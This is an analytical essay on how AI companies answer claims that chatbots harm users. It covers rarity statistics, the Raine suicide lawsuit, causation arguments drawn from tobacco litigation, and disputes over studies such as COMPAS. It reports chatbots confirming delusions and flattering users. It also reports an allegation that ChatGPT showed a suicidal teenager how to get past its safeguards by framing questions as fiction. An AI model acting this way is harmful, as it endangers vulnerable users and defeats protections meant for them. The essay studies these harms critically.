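In January 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, published a study that is a useful contrast because it looked for bad behaviour by the chatbot as well as signs of distress in the user. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to believe false things, or to make judgments or take actions that didn't reflect their own values. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

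The most common severe problem in Anthropic's study was "reality distortion", which includes confirming a user's delusions. The study found the potential for it in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. That figure is the share of conversations in which Claude said something that could seriously mislead someone, while OpenAI's similar figure of 0.07% for psychosis and mania is the share of users who may be ill, whatever ChatGPT said to them.

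Anthropic also wrote that severe disempowerment potential occurs "very rarely", but added in the next sentence that "even a very low rate affects a substantial number of people". Sharma and colleagues calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 conversations a day with potential for severe reality distortion.

They also found moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Anthropic's figures for each kind of disempowerment imply an overall rate between about 0.9% and 1.9%, so conversations about relationships and lifestyle had this potential roughly four to nine times as often as average. About 40% of the conversations involved software, which lowers the average.

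Even an average for people seeking advice can hide much higher rates on some topics. Willison (2026) quotes another Anthropic study, of people asking Claude for personal guidance, which found sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in 9% of conversations. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. For someone worried about a friend who discusses spiritual revelations with Claude, the 38% is more relevant than the average.

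Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018%, signs that the user had acted in a way that didn't reflect their values. They think the true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

The study's grading has a weakness too. The AI's grades were within one level of human grades more than 95% of the time, but a moderate case marked severe counts as a match by that measure. Moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe. If the AI had marked one in ten moderate cases as severe, these would make up more than half of the cases it called severe. As with OpenAI's estimates, a small error rate could have a large effect on a rare category.

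Counting complaints wouldn't have been a good substitute. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of positive ratings than average. A company that calls a harm rare because few users complain may be overlooking people who were pleased to have their delusions confirmed.

### A small error rate over many messages

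The claim that few of a chatbot's answers are bad is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers each person gets. If each answer has a probability p of being harmful, and the failures are independent, the chance that someone receives at least one harmful answer in n messages is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 in 200 answers to people in distress is harmful, someone in distress who sends 300 messages has a 78% chance of receiving at least one harmful answer. The company could truthfully say that 99.5% of these answers were fine, even though most of the people in distress who used it that heavily had received a harmful one.

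*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of gap on much simpler tasks. It gave 18 models 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to get all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row, the five averaged 85.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63%.

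The failures weren't independent, though. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, it would have got all 16 right for about 70% of the groups. It did so for 92.4%, because it kept failing the same few questions and almost always got the others right.

A chatbot with a 2% average failure rate might fail everyone occasionally, or it might fail 2% of people nearly every time. In the second case, most users would never see a problem, and they could sincerely tell a grieving family that the chatbot had always been fine with them.

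Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so their percentages don't apply to everyday use. They also didn't test conversations about mental health. But a company that wants to claim its chatbot is reliable for people in a crisis should run the same kind of test, repeating each conversation and varying its wording, before it quotes an average.

### The "rare bug"

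The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, citing examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles nearly word for word. OpenAI (2024) replied in January that this "regurgitation" was "a rare bug that we are working to drive to zero". It said the newspaper seemed to have "intentionally manipulated prompts", often by including long excerpts of the articles, and to have either told the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts. In a February court filing, OpenAI called the outputs "highly anomalous", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles* (2024).

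So OpenAI was claiming that few outputs were bad and that the prompts were unusual. Outsiders couldn't check how often ordinary users received copied articles, because OpenAI had the logs. OpenAI later proposed to search a sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers suing it. A magistrate judge rejected this, and in January 2026 a district judge upheld her orders to produce all 20 million conversations in the sample, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation.

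The results so far mostly support OpenAI's claim that this is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in their *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September, that their expert had found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million conversations, or 0.00012%. They reported that the publishers' experts had calculated similar or lower rates, and that the longest copied passages were 29 and 43 words. PPC Land reports that both sides' opening expert reports identified 68 alleged cases in 108 million conversations, apparently the two sets of logs combined. At the rate in OpenAI's sample, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 120 verbatim copies daily, most of them presumably short.

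The publishers dispute the sample. In a motion for sanctions in July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had deleted or compressed billions of conversations, making them unsearchable, and had substituted other logs for millions the publishers had requested. If the missing conversations were more likely to contain copied articles, the reported rate would be too low, though random losses wouldn't matter much in a sample of 20 million. The publishers also alleged that OpenAI had told the court it couldn't search its logs for their articles when it had already done so. If so, OpenAI could have backed up its claims about rarity much sooner. The motion was still pending in September, according to PPC Land.

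Experts on both sides also tried to make the models reproduce articles. According to OpenAI's brief, they recovered parts of some articles with deliberate effort, usually a small fraction of the text. This fits OpenAI's argument that copying depends heavily on the prompt. But it also means the models had retained some of the articles' wording, which counting ordinary conversations would barely reveal.

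Whether rarity is a good defence depends on which accusation OpenAI is answering. If the accusation is that people use ChatGPT to read the *Times* without paying, then how often it reproduces articles for ordinary users is highly relevant. If it is that the models have memorised articles, then deliberately trying to extract them is a reasonable test, however few users would try it. The publishers' main complaint is that OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models, and how often the models reproduce those articles doesn't settle whether OpenAI was allowed to copy them.

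The argument about unusual prompts is weaker when the person writing them is also the person at risk. Pasting half a news article into ChatGPT doesn't make anyone vulnerable, but someone who is losing touch with reality may talk to a chatbot for hours about a secret mission. Such prompts are rare among all users but may be typical of the people a safeguard is supposed to protect. OpenAI has accepted part of this point by testing long conversations separately, and its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safeguards for risks that emerge gradually.

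### Normalizing harm and defining the measure

OpenAI's use of "extremely rare" in an October 2025 post only weakly matches tactic 18 in Goldberg and Vandenberg's list, normalizing negative outcomes. The company used the phrase to explain why its estimates were uncertain, and most of the post describes what it had changed to protect users. The match would be much closer if a company gave the same percentage to a family asking why its chatbot had failed their child.

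The October figures also partly fit tactic 11, defining how to measure. OpenAI decided what counted as a sign of distress and as a good response, though it consulted more than 170 clinicians. Outsiders couldn't see the conversations or try different definitions, which is a problem. But the tactic also involves undermining critics' measurements, and OpenAI wasn't attacking anyone else's count.

OpenAI's proposal in the copyright case to hand over only the results of its own search came closer. The publishers would have had to rely on OpenAI to find the evidence against it. OpenAI objected to producing the full sample because of users' privacy, which is a serious concern, but the court addressed it by having OpenAI remove identifying details and restrict access. Anthropic tried another approach in a 2026 pilot, running analyses for researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a group that evaluates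 AI models, on about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic paid for the work and its lawyers reviewed the plans, so the pilot wasn't fully independent, but outsiders helped choose what to measure.

Companies also have good reason to care whether a harm is rare. An engineer who can fix only one problem this month needs to know how often each one occurs and how bad it is. A fault that annoys 1 in 1,000 users may deserve less attention than one that endangers the life of 1 in 100,000.

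Rarity should also affect which precautions a company takes. In the middle row of the false-positive example, 500 of the 900 people flagged were fine. Showing all 900 a crisis line number would do little harm, but calling the police about all of them would mean 500 needless visits. A company can fairly cite rarity as a reason to choose the gentler safeguard, but not as a reason to have no safeguard.

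Aviation reports rare disasters better. Safety reports give the number of fatal accidents as well as the rate per million flights, and investigators still examine each crash to find out what went wrong. An AI company could similarly report how many users showed signs of a crisis, what percentage of them received a bad response, roughly how many people that was, and how accurate its detection is. If it then called the failures rare, readers could judge whether they were rare enough.

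## Blaming the user's condition or conduct

Even when a harm is rare, the company has to explain it to the family of the person harmed. It often points to the user, saying that they were already ill or suicidal, or that they broke the rules. People tend to confuse these two arguments, but prior illness affects whether the product caused the harm, while rule-breaking affects whether the company is to blame even though the product contributed.

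A company can blame a user's condition without blaming their conduct, or the reverse. In July 2026 a Californian man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. A company could say that such a man was already ill even if he had followed every rule. If a healthy user broke the rules to commit fraud, the company could still blame the user's conduct.

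### OpenAI's answer to the Raine family

OpenAI used both arguments in November 2025, when it answered the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death. On the question of cause, its lawyers pointed to the years of suicidal thoughts he had described to ChatGPT, and to the more than 100 times the chatbot had referred him to help. Claims Journal reports that they also cited messages in which he said people he had turned to for help had ignored him.

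OpenAI argued that if anything could count as a cause of Adam Raine's suicide, it was at least partly his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* lists three rules that OpenAI accused him of breaking, which prohibited using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for suicide or self-harm, and getting around its safety measures.

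That list of misuses is partly legal routine, though it sounds callous. A defendant in California that leaves a defence out of its answer can lose the right to raise it later, so lawyers tend to include every defence that might apply, even ones that conflict with each other. The list is therefore weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI believes about Adam.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". His parents had already argued in their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), that his death resulted from design choices and not a "glitch or unforeseen edge case". The choices they blame include a memory that stored personal details and a tendency to affirm whatever the user felt. They allege that the memory recorded Adam's age as 16, and that OpenAI's systems flagged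 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence.

These are allegations, but the logs should show whether most of them are true. The family's own complaint also supports OpenAI on one point, because it quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Both sides have therefore presented evidence that he was vulnerable before he used ChatGPT, but they disagree about what it implies.

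OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted "selective portions of his chats that require more context". The complaint is fair if it's true, but checking it requires reading the rest of the transcripts, which OpenAI gave the court under seal, citing their sensitivity. In December, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only a select portion of them sealed. Since the parents want most of their son's conversations on the public record, they do not seem to be hiding the context.

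A jury may not consider any of this for years. In February 2026 a judge combined the Raines' case with eleven others and paused them all until a new judge could take over (Superior Court of California, *Order re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. By July there were about two dozen such suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Lawyers filed four more in October, the same week eight states brought their own cases (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

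In the meantime, OpenAI has asked people to "reserve judgment". That's reasonable advice about who was to blame for one death, but parents must decide before the verdict whether to let a child use ChatGPT.

### Does being vulnerable mean it would have happened anyway?

The best-known version of the first argument came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser. On the *All-In* podcast in August 2025, he compared concern about "AI psychosis" to the moral panic over social media. He cited a psychiatrist who doubted that chatbots could induce psychosis in someone with no other risk factors, and concluded that the cases were "a manifestation or outlet for pre-existing problems". He blamed the country's wider mental health crisis on the pandemic and lockdowns.

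A moral panic is public alarm out of proportion to the threat. Sacks may have been right that the headlines had outrun the evidence, since in August 2025 nobody had good figures for how common these cases were. But his remark about existing problems is a separate claim, and it works as an argument against blaming chatbots only with a step that he left out:

1. The user was already vulnerable.
2. So the harm would have happened anyway.
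3. So the product did not cause it.

If the same harm would have happened at the same time without the product, it's hard to see how the product made any difference. But a pre-existing problem doesn't show that the harm would have happened anyway. Someone with a peanut allergy has a pre-existing problem, and without it the peanut would have been harmless, but we still say that the peanut caused the reaction. A vulnerable person is more likely than others to come to harm, and a product could still trigger an illness that might never have appeared, bring one on years early, or turn a mild episode into a severe one.

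The argument that "it would have happened anyway" is particularly weak for suicide. Earlier self-harm is among the strongest known risk factors, yet a 2002 review by Owens, Horrocks and House found that only 0.5% to 2% of people who had harmed themselves died by suicide within a year. After nine years the figure was above 5%. These rates are far higher than the general population's, but they also mean that the great majority of people at high risk survive, and that what happens to them during a crisis can matter a lot.

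A product can cause a large share of the harm even when nearly every victim is vulnerable. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has a million users, 50,000 of whom are prone to some illness, and it raises the risk of that illness only for them.

| | Prone to the illness | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Cases a year without the chatbot | 500 | 10 |
| Cases a year with the chatbot | 750 | 10 |

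The chatbot caused 250 of the 760 cases, or about a third. A journalist who investigated all 760 would find that 750 of the people, or about 99%, had a history of problems. A defender could truthfully report this and wrongly conclude that the chatbot was just an outlet for them.

A user's history can still be relevant. Suppose a man has had a manic episode every spring for ten years, and this spring he had another while using a chatbot. His history is a good reason to doubt that the chatbot caused the episode, although it might have made it worse. If he had the same diagnosis but had been well for ten years, and fell ill two weeks after he began talking to a chatbot all night, the diagnosis would be a much weaker reason for doubt. A company that cites a user's history should say what timing and severity of harm that history would lead us to expect, instead of just mentioning the diagnosis.

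OpenAI's hundred referrals also need careful interpretation. A fair account of Adam's conversations has to include them, because they show that a safeguard was working at least some of the time. But they can't show what effect the other messages had. If a pharmacist told a customer a hundred times to see a doctor and also sold him a dangerous quantity of pills, the warnings would count in the pharmacist's favour, but we would still want to know about the sale.

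OpenAI seems to accept that chatbots can affect people who are already in trouble. In a post about its safeguards, published the day the family sued, it said its top priority was making sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). That priority would be pointless if ChatGPT's responses couldn't affect such moments. In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

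### What the clinical evidence can tell us

In the most detailed published case, Joseph Pierre and colleagues at UCSF described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The doctors read her chat logs and found that the chatbot had encouraged the belief and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication, but relapsed three months later and was briefly hospitalized again.

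This is about as strong as evidence from a single case gets, because the logs show the chatbot reinforcing the woman's delusion line by line. It still can't isolate the chatbot's effect, since she was also short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. Her relapse doesn't isolate it either. She was using chatbots heavily again, but she had also stopped the antipsychotic and resumed the stimulants.

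In a 2026 review in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London thought that chatbots might validate or amplify delusions, especially in people already vulnerable to psychosis, but that it was unclear whether a chatbot could produce psychosis in someone without that vulnerability. Much of their material came from press reports. Journalists choose striking cases and often can't see the person's medical history, so their reports can help explain how chatbots might do harm but are little help in estimating how often they do.

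Søren Østergaard's group at Aarhus University looked for cases more systematically, searching the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for mentions of chatbots and reading the matches. In 38 patients, the notes suggested that using a chatbot had done some harm, such as reinforcing a delusion. That is about 1 patient in 1,400, several times the rate of AI psychosis that Bergson and colleagues found in American records. The two figures are compatible because the Danish team also counted other harms, including suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

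The count of 38 could be far too low, since it includes only patients who mentioned the chatbot and whose clinician wrote it down. It could also be too high as a count of cases chatbots caused, because patients whose delusions involved ChatGPT might have been just as deluded about something else, and the study had no comparison group. Everyone in the study was already a psychiatric patient, so it can't show whether healthy people are at risk.

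In 2026, Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 young adults, not just clinic patients, about their risk of psychosis, how often and why they used AI, and whether they'd had delusion-like experiences involving it. Because the survey asked about everything at once, a link between risk and AI use can't show which came first. Questionnaires about unusual experiences also pick up many people who will never become psychotic.

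Researchers can test the chatbot's half of the conversation directly. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) tested eight language models in 16 scripted conversations each, in which a simulated user became steadily more deluded. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested help or tried to steer the user to safety. This is good evidence that those models often failed to do something a sensible friend would do. But the study involved no real users, and companies have since replaced most of the models.

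Together, this evidence makes it quite likely that chatbots have made some vulnerable people worse. The behaviour appears in the logs, psychiatrists would expect it to do harm, and clinicians in two countries have independently noticed patients who seem to have been harmed by it. Nobody has shown how often this harm happens, whether chatbots raise the overall rate of psychosis or suicide, or whether they can cause psychosis in someone with no prior vulnerability.

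Critics sometimes forget that a user's psychosis may have had another cause. The plaintiffs' lawyers who asked the Superior Court of California to combine the ChatGPT cases wrote that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", as though this were established. Seven of those suits alleged that ChatGPT had harmed people even when they had no earlier mental health problems, according to Fortune (2025). Perhaps it did, but families don't always know about earlier problems, and a first episode of psychosis by definition has no earlier episode to warn of it. Many people have their first episode in early adulthood, when many people also use chatbots a lot.

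### R. A. Fisher and the smoker's constitution

The tobacco industry used a version of this argument. In the late 1950s Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, suggested that smoking might not cause lung cancer, and that some people's genes might instead give them both a taste for cigarettes and a tendency to develop cancer. As evidence that genes influenced who smoked, he pointed out that identical twins were more alike in their smoking habits than fraternal twins.

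Fisher smoked and was a paid consultant to the British tobacco manufacturers, but he was right that genes affect smoking and that a shared cause can make two things correlate when neither causes the other.

Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered him in 1959 with a piece of arithmetic that is still useful. Suppose smoking is harmless, and a hidden trait multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. If a share p₁ of smokers and a share p₀ of non-smokers have the trait, smokers will appear to have a relative risk of:

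(1 + p₁(k − 1)) / (1 + p₀(k − 1))

This can never exceed p₁/p₀, however large k is. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so to explain this, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 12% of non-smokers had it, more than 100% of smokers would need to have it. Nobody had found a trait with close to that difference between smokers and non-smokers.

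Other evidence supported the same conclusion. People who quit smoking had a lower risk of lung cancer than those who continued, although quitting doesn't change anyone's genes. Lung cancer had also become much more common within a few decades, too quickly for a change in the population's constitution to explain it. Much later, researchers on the Nordic Twin Study of Cancer examined pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had smoked. The smokers were about five times as likely to get lung cancer, though each pair had the same genes.

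The suggestion that troubled people are drawn to chatbots has the same form as Fisher's hypothesis, but it is currently much harder to rule out. Cornfield could rule out a hidden trait because the relative risk was large. No one has measured the relative risk for chatbots, so loneliness or an oncoming illness might still account for any link.

Sacks's phrase about existing problems doesn't distinguish between two hypotheses. One is that a trait leads people both to use chatbots heavily and to fall ill, so the chatbot doesn't cause the illness, just as Fisher thought cigarettes didn't. The other is that a trait makes chatbots dangerous to the people who have it, as an allergy makes peanuts dangerous. Only the first hypothesis clears the product of blame, but "the user was already vulnerable" is true under both, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

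Some of the tests that refuted Fisher's argument would help here. Researchers could see whether people's delusions fade faster when they stop using a chatbot, allowing for any treatment that starts at the same time. They could also see what happens when the chatbot changes but the users don't. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI has the logs from those weeks, which could show whether signs of delusion rose and fell with the update. If they did, vulnerability alone couldn't explain it, because the users' genes and childhoods stayed the same throughout.

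Goldberg and Vandenberg would classify Fisher's idea as tactic 9, blaming other causes. OpenAI's remarks about Adam's history resemble this tactic, but OpenAI raised a risk factor that Adam himself had described, in a case where the product's effect is still in dispute. The tobacco companies, by contrast, kept promoting alternative causes of lung cancer long after the evidence had ruled them out as a full explanation.

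### Misuse that a company can see coming

The argument about misuse needs separate treatment because it could succeed even if ChatGPT did contribute to a death. If someone dies using a hairdryer in the bath after reading a label warning against it, the hairdryer contributed to the death, but most people would put a good share of the blame on the user.

The law has long dealt with this through the idea of foreseeable misuse, a use the maker didn't intend but could reasonably have expected, such as standing on a chair or opening a paint tin with a screwdriver. A maker has to account for such uses in its design and warnings, and can't escape responsibility simply by forbidding them. In a 1980 American case, a court held a carmaker liable after a tyre came apart on a sports car travelling at more than 100 miles an hour, even though the driver had been drinking. The company had sold a powerful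 car with tyres that weren't safe at such speeds, and it could have guessed that some buyers would drive it fast.

By that standard, "unforeseeable use" looks like the weakest item on OpenAI's list. A month before filing its answer, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also trained ChatGPT to recognise and respond to such conversations. OpenAI's best argument on cause is that ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times, but it could hardly have done so if nobody at OpenAI had imagined that a suicidal person might use it.

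OpenAI could make the narrower claim that Adam got past the safeguards in a way it couldn't have predicted. The family alleges that ChatGPT showed him how. When he asked about suicide, they say, it offered to help if he was asking for a piece of writing. If the full transcript bears this out, it's very hard to describe what he did next as an unforeseeable way around the safeguards. OpenAI's position is stronger if the transcript shows that he had already tried the same thing many times.

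A more basic problem with the rule against discussing self-harm is that a suicidal teenager who asks about suicide breaks it because he is suicidal. He needs protection for the same reason, so a company that relies on the rule has, in effect, withdrawn its protection from the people who need it most. The rule is a weak answer to his parents, though it can still be useful in other ways, such as giving the company grounds to refuse a request.

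The same goes for the term telling users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth. The Raines' complaint isn't that Adam believed a false statement, so advice that is sensible for checking a date or a tax rule doesn't address it.

Showing that a misuse was foreseeable isn't enough to win the case. Everyone can foresee that some people will hurt themselves with kitchen knives, but we don't expect shops to stop selling them. The family still has to show that a safer design was possible or that OpenAI should have given better warnings, and that the change would have made a difference. The family points out that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and alleges that the company chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, Bloomberg Law reports. That's a good point about what was technically possible, but OpenAI could reasonably reply that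 refusing to reproduce a song is harmless, while shutting out someone who has just said they want to die might not be.

Juries in California can divide responsibility between the maker of a defective product and the person who misused it, and reduce the damages to match. They judge a child's conduct by what could be expected of a child of that age. How these rules apply to chatbots is still mostly guesswork. The lawyers suing OpenAI admitted in their petition to a "paucity of appellate authority", meaning that higher courts have hardly ruled on such cases.

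### The smoker's free choice

Tobacco companies relied heavily on the related defence that smokers knew the risks and chose to smoke. It sometimes worked. In 1988 a New Jersey jury considered the case of Rose Cipollone, who had smoked for about forty years and died of lung cancer. The jury found that the cigarette maker Liggett should have warned her before warning labels appeared in 1966, but it also held her 80% responsible, so her family recovered nothing on that claim. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 on a different claim, but an appeals court later set the award aside.

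The defence has some merit, because adults do dangerous things for pleasure, and a maker that is honest about the danger has done much of what we can ask of it. But the tobacco companies weren't honest. They denied publicly that cigarettes had been proved harmful, then told juries that everybody knew the danger. Smokers can't make an informed choice when the seller is disputing the information they need. Nicotine is also addictive, and most smokers start in their teens.

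An AI company would repeat the tobacco companies' contradiction if it advertised a chatbot as a safe companion for lonely people and then told a court that any sensible person would have known not to confide in it. The accusation is fair only if the advertisement and the court filing really conflict. OpenAI's statements conflict less directly than the tobacco companies' did, because it had publicly said that its safeguards were imperfect before it responded to the Raines' lawsuit. Its position is still in tension, because it welcomes people who want emotional support but treats the most desperate of them as rule-breakers.

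The word "choice" also fits the cases differently, because Cipollone chose to smoke on thousands of ordinary days over decades, while Adam used ChatGPT for seven months and was in crisis for much of that time.

### Taking the victim as you find him

Under the eggshell skull rule, a defendant can't reduce the damages by arguing that a less vulnerable person would have been unharmed. In *Vosburg v. Putney*, a Wisconsin schoolboy had lightly kicked a classmate on the shin in 1889. Neither boy knew that an earlier injury had left the leg vulnerable. The kick set off an infection, and the classmate lost the use of the leg. The courts held the kicker responsible for all of the harm, though a healthy boy would barely have noticed the kick.

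This rule doesn't settle the chatbot cases, though people sometimes quote it as if it did. It determines how much harm a wrongdoer has to pay for once somebody has shown that there was a wrong and that it caused harm, but it doesn't help prove either. If the victim was already ill, the defendant normally pays only for making him worse. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which can mean that the wrong doesn't count as the legal cause of the death. They recognise exceptions, such as when the wrong caused the state of mind that led to the suicide. OpenAI may therefore have a good legal argument about causation that has nothing to do with Adam's character.

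As a moral principle, the rule applies more strongly to a chatbot company than to the schoolboy, who didn't know the other boy's leg was already injured. A company with 900 million weekly users knows that many of them are psychotic, manic or suicidal in any given week, even if it can't identify them all. They are part of its market, just as people with allergies are part of a food company's.

Deciding what a company owes vulnerable users is harder. Food companies still sell peanuts despite allergies, but they label the packet. No chatbot could be safe for every user, and one that treated everyone as a potential patient would be tiresome for most people and might drive those in trouble to something worse. A user's vulnerability isn't a complete defence, but it does affect which precautions are worth taking. When a group is known to be vulnerable, that is a much stronger reason to build a safeguard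 for them than to excuse the lack of one.

### A criminal and a distressed teenager

Blaming the user is sometimes right. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting. Whether it could have known depends on what he typed. If that argument is true, it bears directly on whether OpenAI is liable, and in any case most of the blame for a murder belongs to the murderer.

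Whether it's fair to blame a user for getting past a safeguard depends on whom the safeguard is meant to protect. Safeguards against criminals protect other people from the user. A fraudster who spends a week inventing false identities to get past one is doing exactly what the company tried to stop, so it's fair to blame him, though we can still ask whether the safeguard was good enough. But when a teenager gets past a safeguard against suicide, it has failed the person it was meant to protect. Similarly, when a small child opens a bottle with a child-resistant cap, chemists ask whether the cap works rather than blaming the child.

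A sixteen-year-old isn't a small child, and some cases are harder to judge. An adult in despair might give no sign of his age or state of mind and tell a consistent, believable lie about why he wants some information. The company would have very little to go on, and it couldn't avoid giving him the information without refusing the same request from a great many honest people. It could fairly say that it had taken reasonable care and that he had deceived it.

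Adam's parents give a nearly opposite account. They say the chatbot had information about his age, he told it repeatedly that he was suicidal, and OpenAI's own systems flagged hundreds of his messages. If the transcripts confirm this, it won't matter much which rules he broke.

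## Attacking the study or its authors

When the evidence is a study of thousands of answers rather than one person's transcript, a company can't blame the user. It may instead reply that the study is flawed or that its authors have an agenda. Goldberg and Vandenberg list these as tactics 1 and 22, attacking study design and attacking opponents. But many studies are flawed, and scientists often criticise each other's work, so we need a way to tell real criticism from an imitation.

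Tobacco companies imitated scientific criticism in 2012, when the British government was considering standardised cigarette packs without logos or brand colours. A government-commissioned review of 37 studies had found strong evidence that such packs would be less appealing. Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues (2014), in *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*, analysed the replies from British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco International (JTI). JTI's experts called all 23 of the studies they examined unreliable, although the government's reviewers had rated 21 of them as medium quality and two as high.

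Ulucanlar and colleagues call this "mimicked scientific critique", because the experts used the vocabulary of peer review without its standards. They treated any limitation as a reason to discard a study. They asked whether each study could justify the policy on its own and ignored what the studies showed together. BAT wouldn't consider evidence about how packs affect people's perceptions until somebody had shown that plain packs changed how much people smoke. Nobody could show that until a country introduced them. The companies also left out the industry's own research on packaging, and Ulucanlar and colleagues treat that omission as a separate tactic. Documents from earlier lawsuits had revealed some of that research, including findings that a pack's style can affect how smokers think a cigarette tastes.

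One objection concerned a study of how young women rated different packs. The researchers had reduced a five-point scale to two categories, which JTI's expert called "completely unacceptable". Merging categories can distort a result, so the objection was worth checking, but the researchers had also analysed the full five-point ratings and found the same pattern.

Two questions therefore help when a company attacks a study:

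- Would the alleged flaw change the result?
- Has the company published data that would show it?

The question about data matters only when an objection depends on the company's own records. Anyone can check without those records whether a researcher has added up a column wrongly.

Ulucanlar and colleagues also suggest checking who paid for a critique, whether it is aimed at regulators instead of scientists, and whether the critics work in the same field as the researchers. The answers can be good reasons to read a critique carefully, but the first would make almost any company defending its product look suspicious, even if the company was right.

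### Northpointe and the COMPAS risk score

Some American courts use a score called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In May 2016 Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they were charged with a new crime over the next two years. Among those who weren't, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants.

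Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure of fairness. It argued that a score is fair if black and white defendants with the same label are about equally likely to reoffend. By ProPublica's own figures, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS labelled higher risk reoffended.

Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose a score finds 60% of the people who will reoffend in each of two groups, but reoffending is more common in group A.

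| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Will reoffend, labelled high risk | 300 | 120 |
| Won't reoffend, labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are correct | 75% | 75% |
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 20% | 5% |

The high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, as Northpointe wanted, but someone in group A who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get it. ProPublica found this kind of gap. Wrongly labelling 25 people in group A instead of 100 would lower that group's false positive rate from 20% to 5%, but then about 92% of its high-risk labels would be correct, compared with 75% in group B.

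The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why this happens. If p is the share of a group who reoffend, v is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and s is the share of reoffenders whom the score finds, then:

share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

If v and s are the same for two groups but p differs, the result must differ too, unless the score produces no false accusations. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related theorem in 2016.

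Northpointe's main objection therefore passes the test. A gap like the one ProPublica found can appear even when a score is equally reliable for both groups, so the gap alone doesn't show that COMPAS exaggerated the risk of black defendants. Northpointe also used the data ProPublica had published, so it didn't ask anyone to trust private records.
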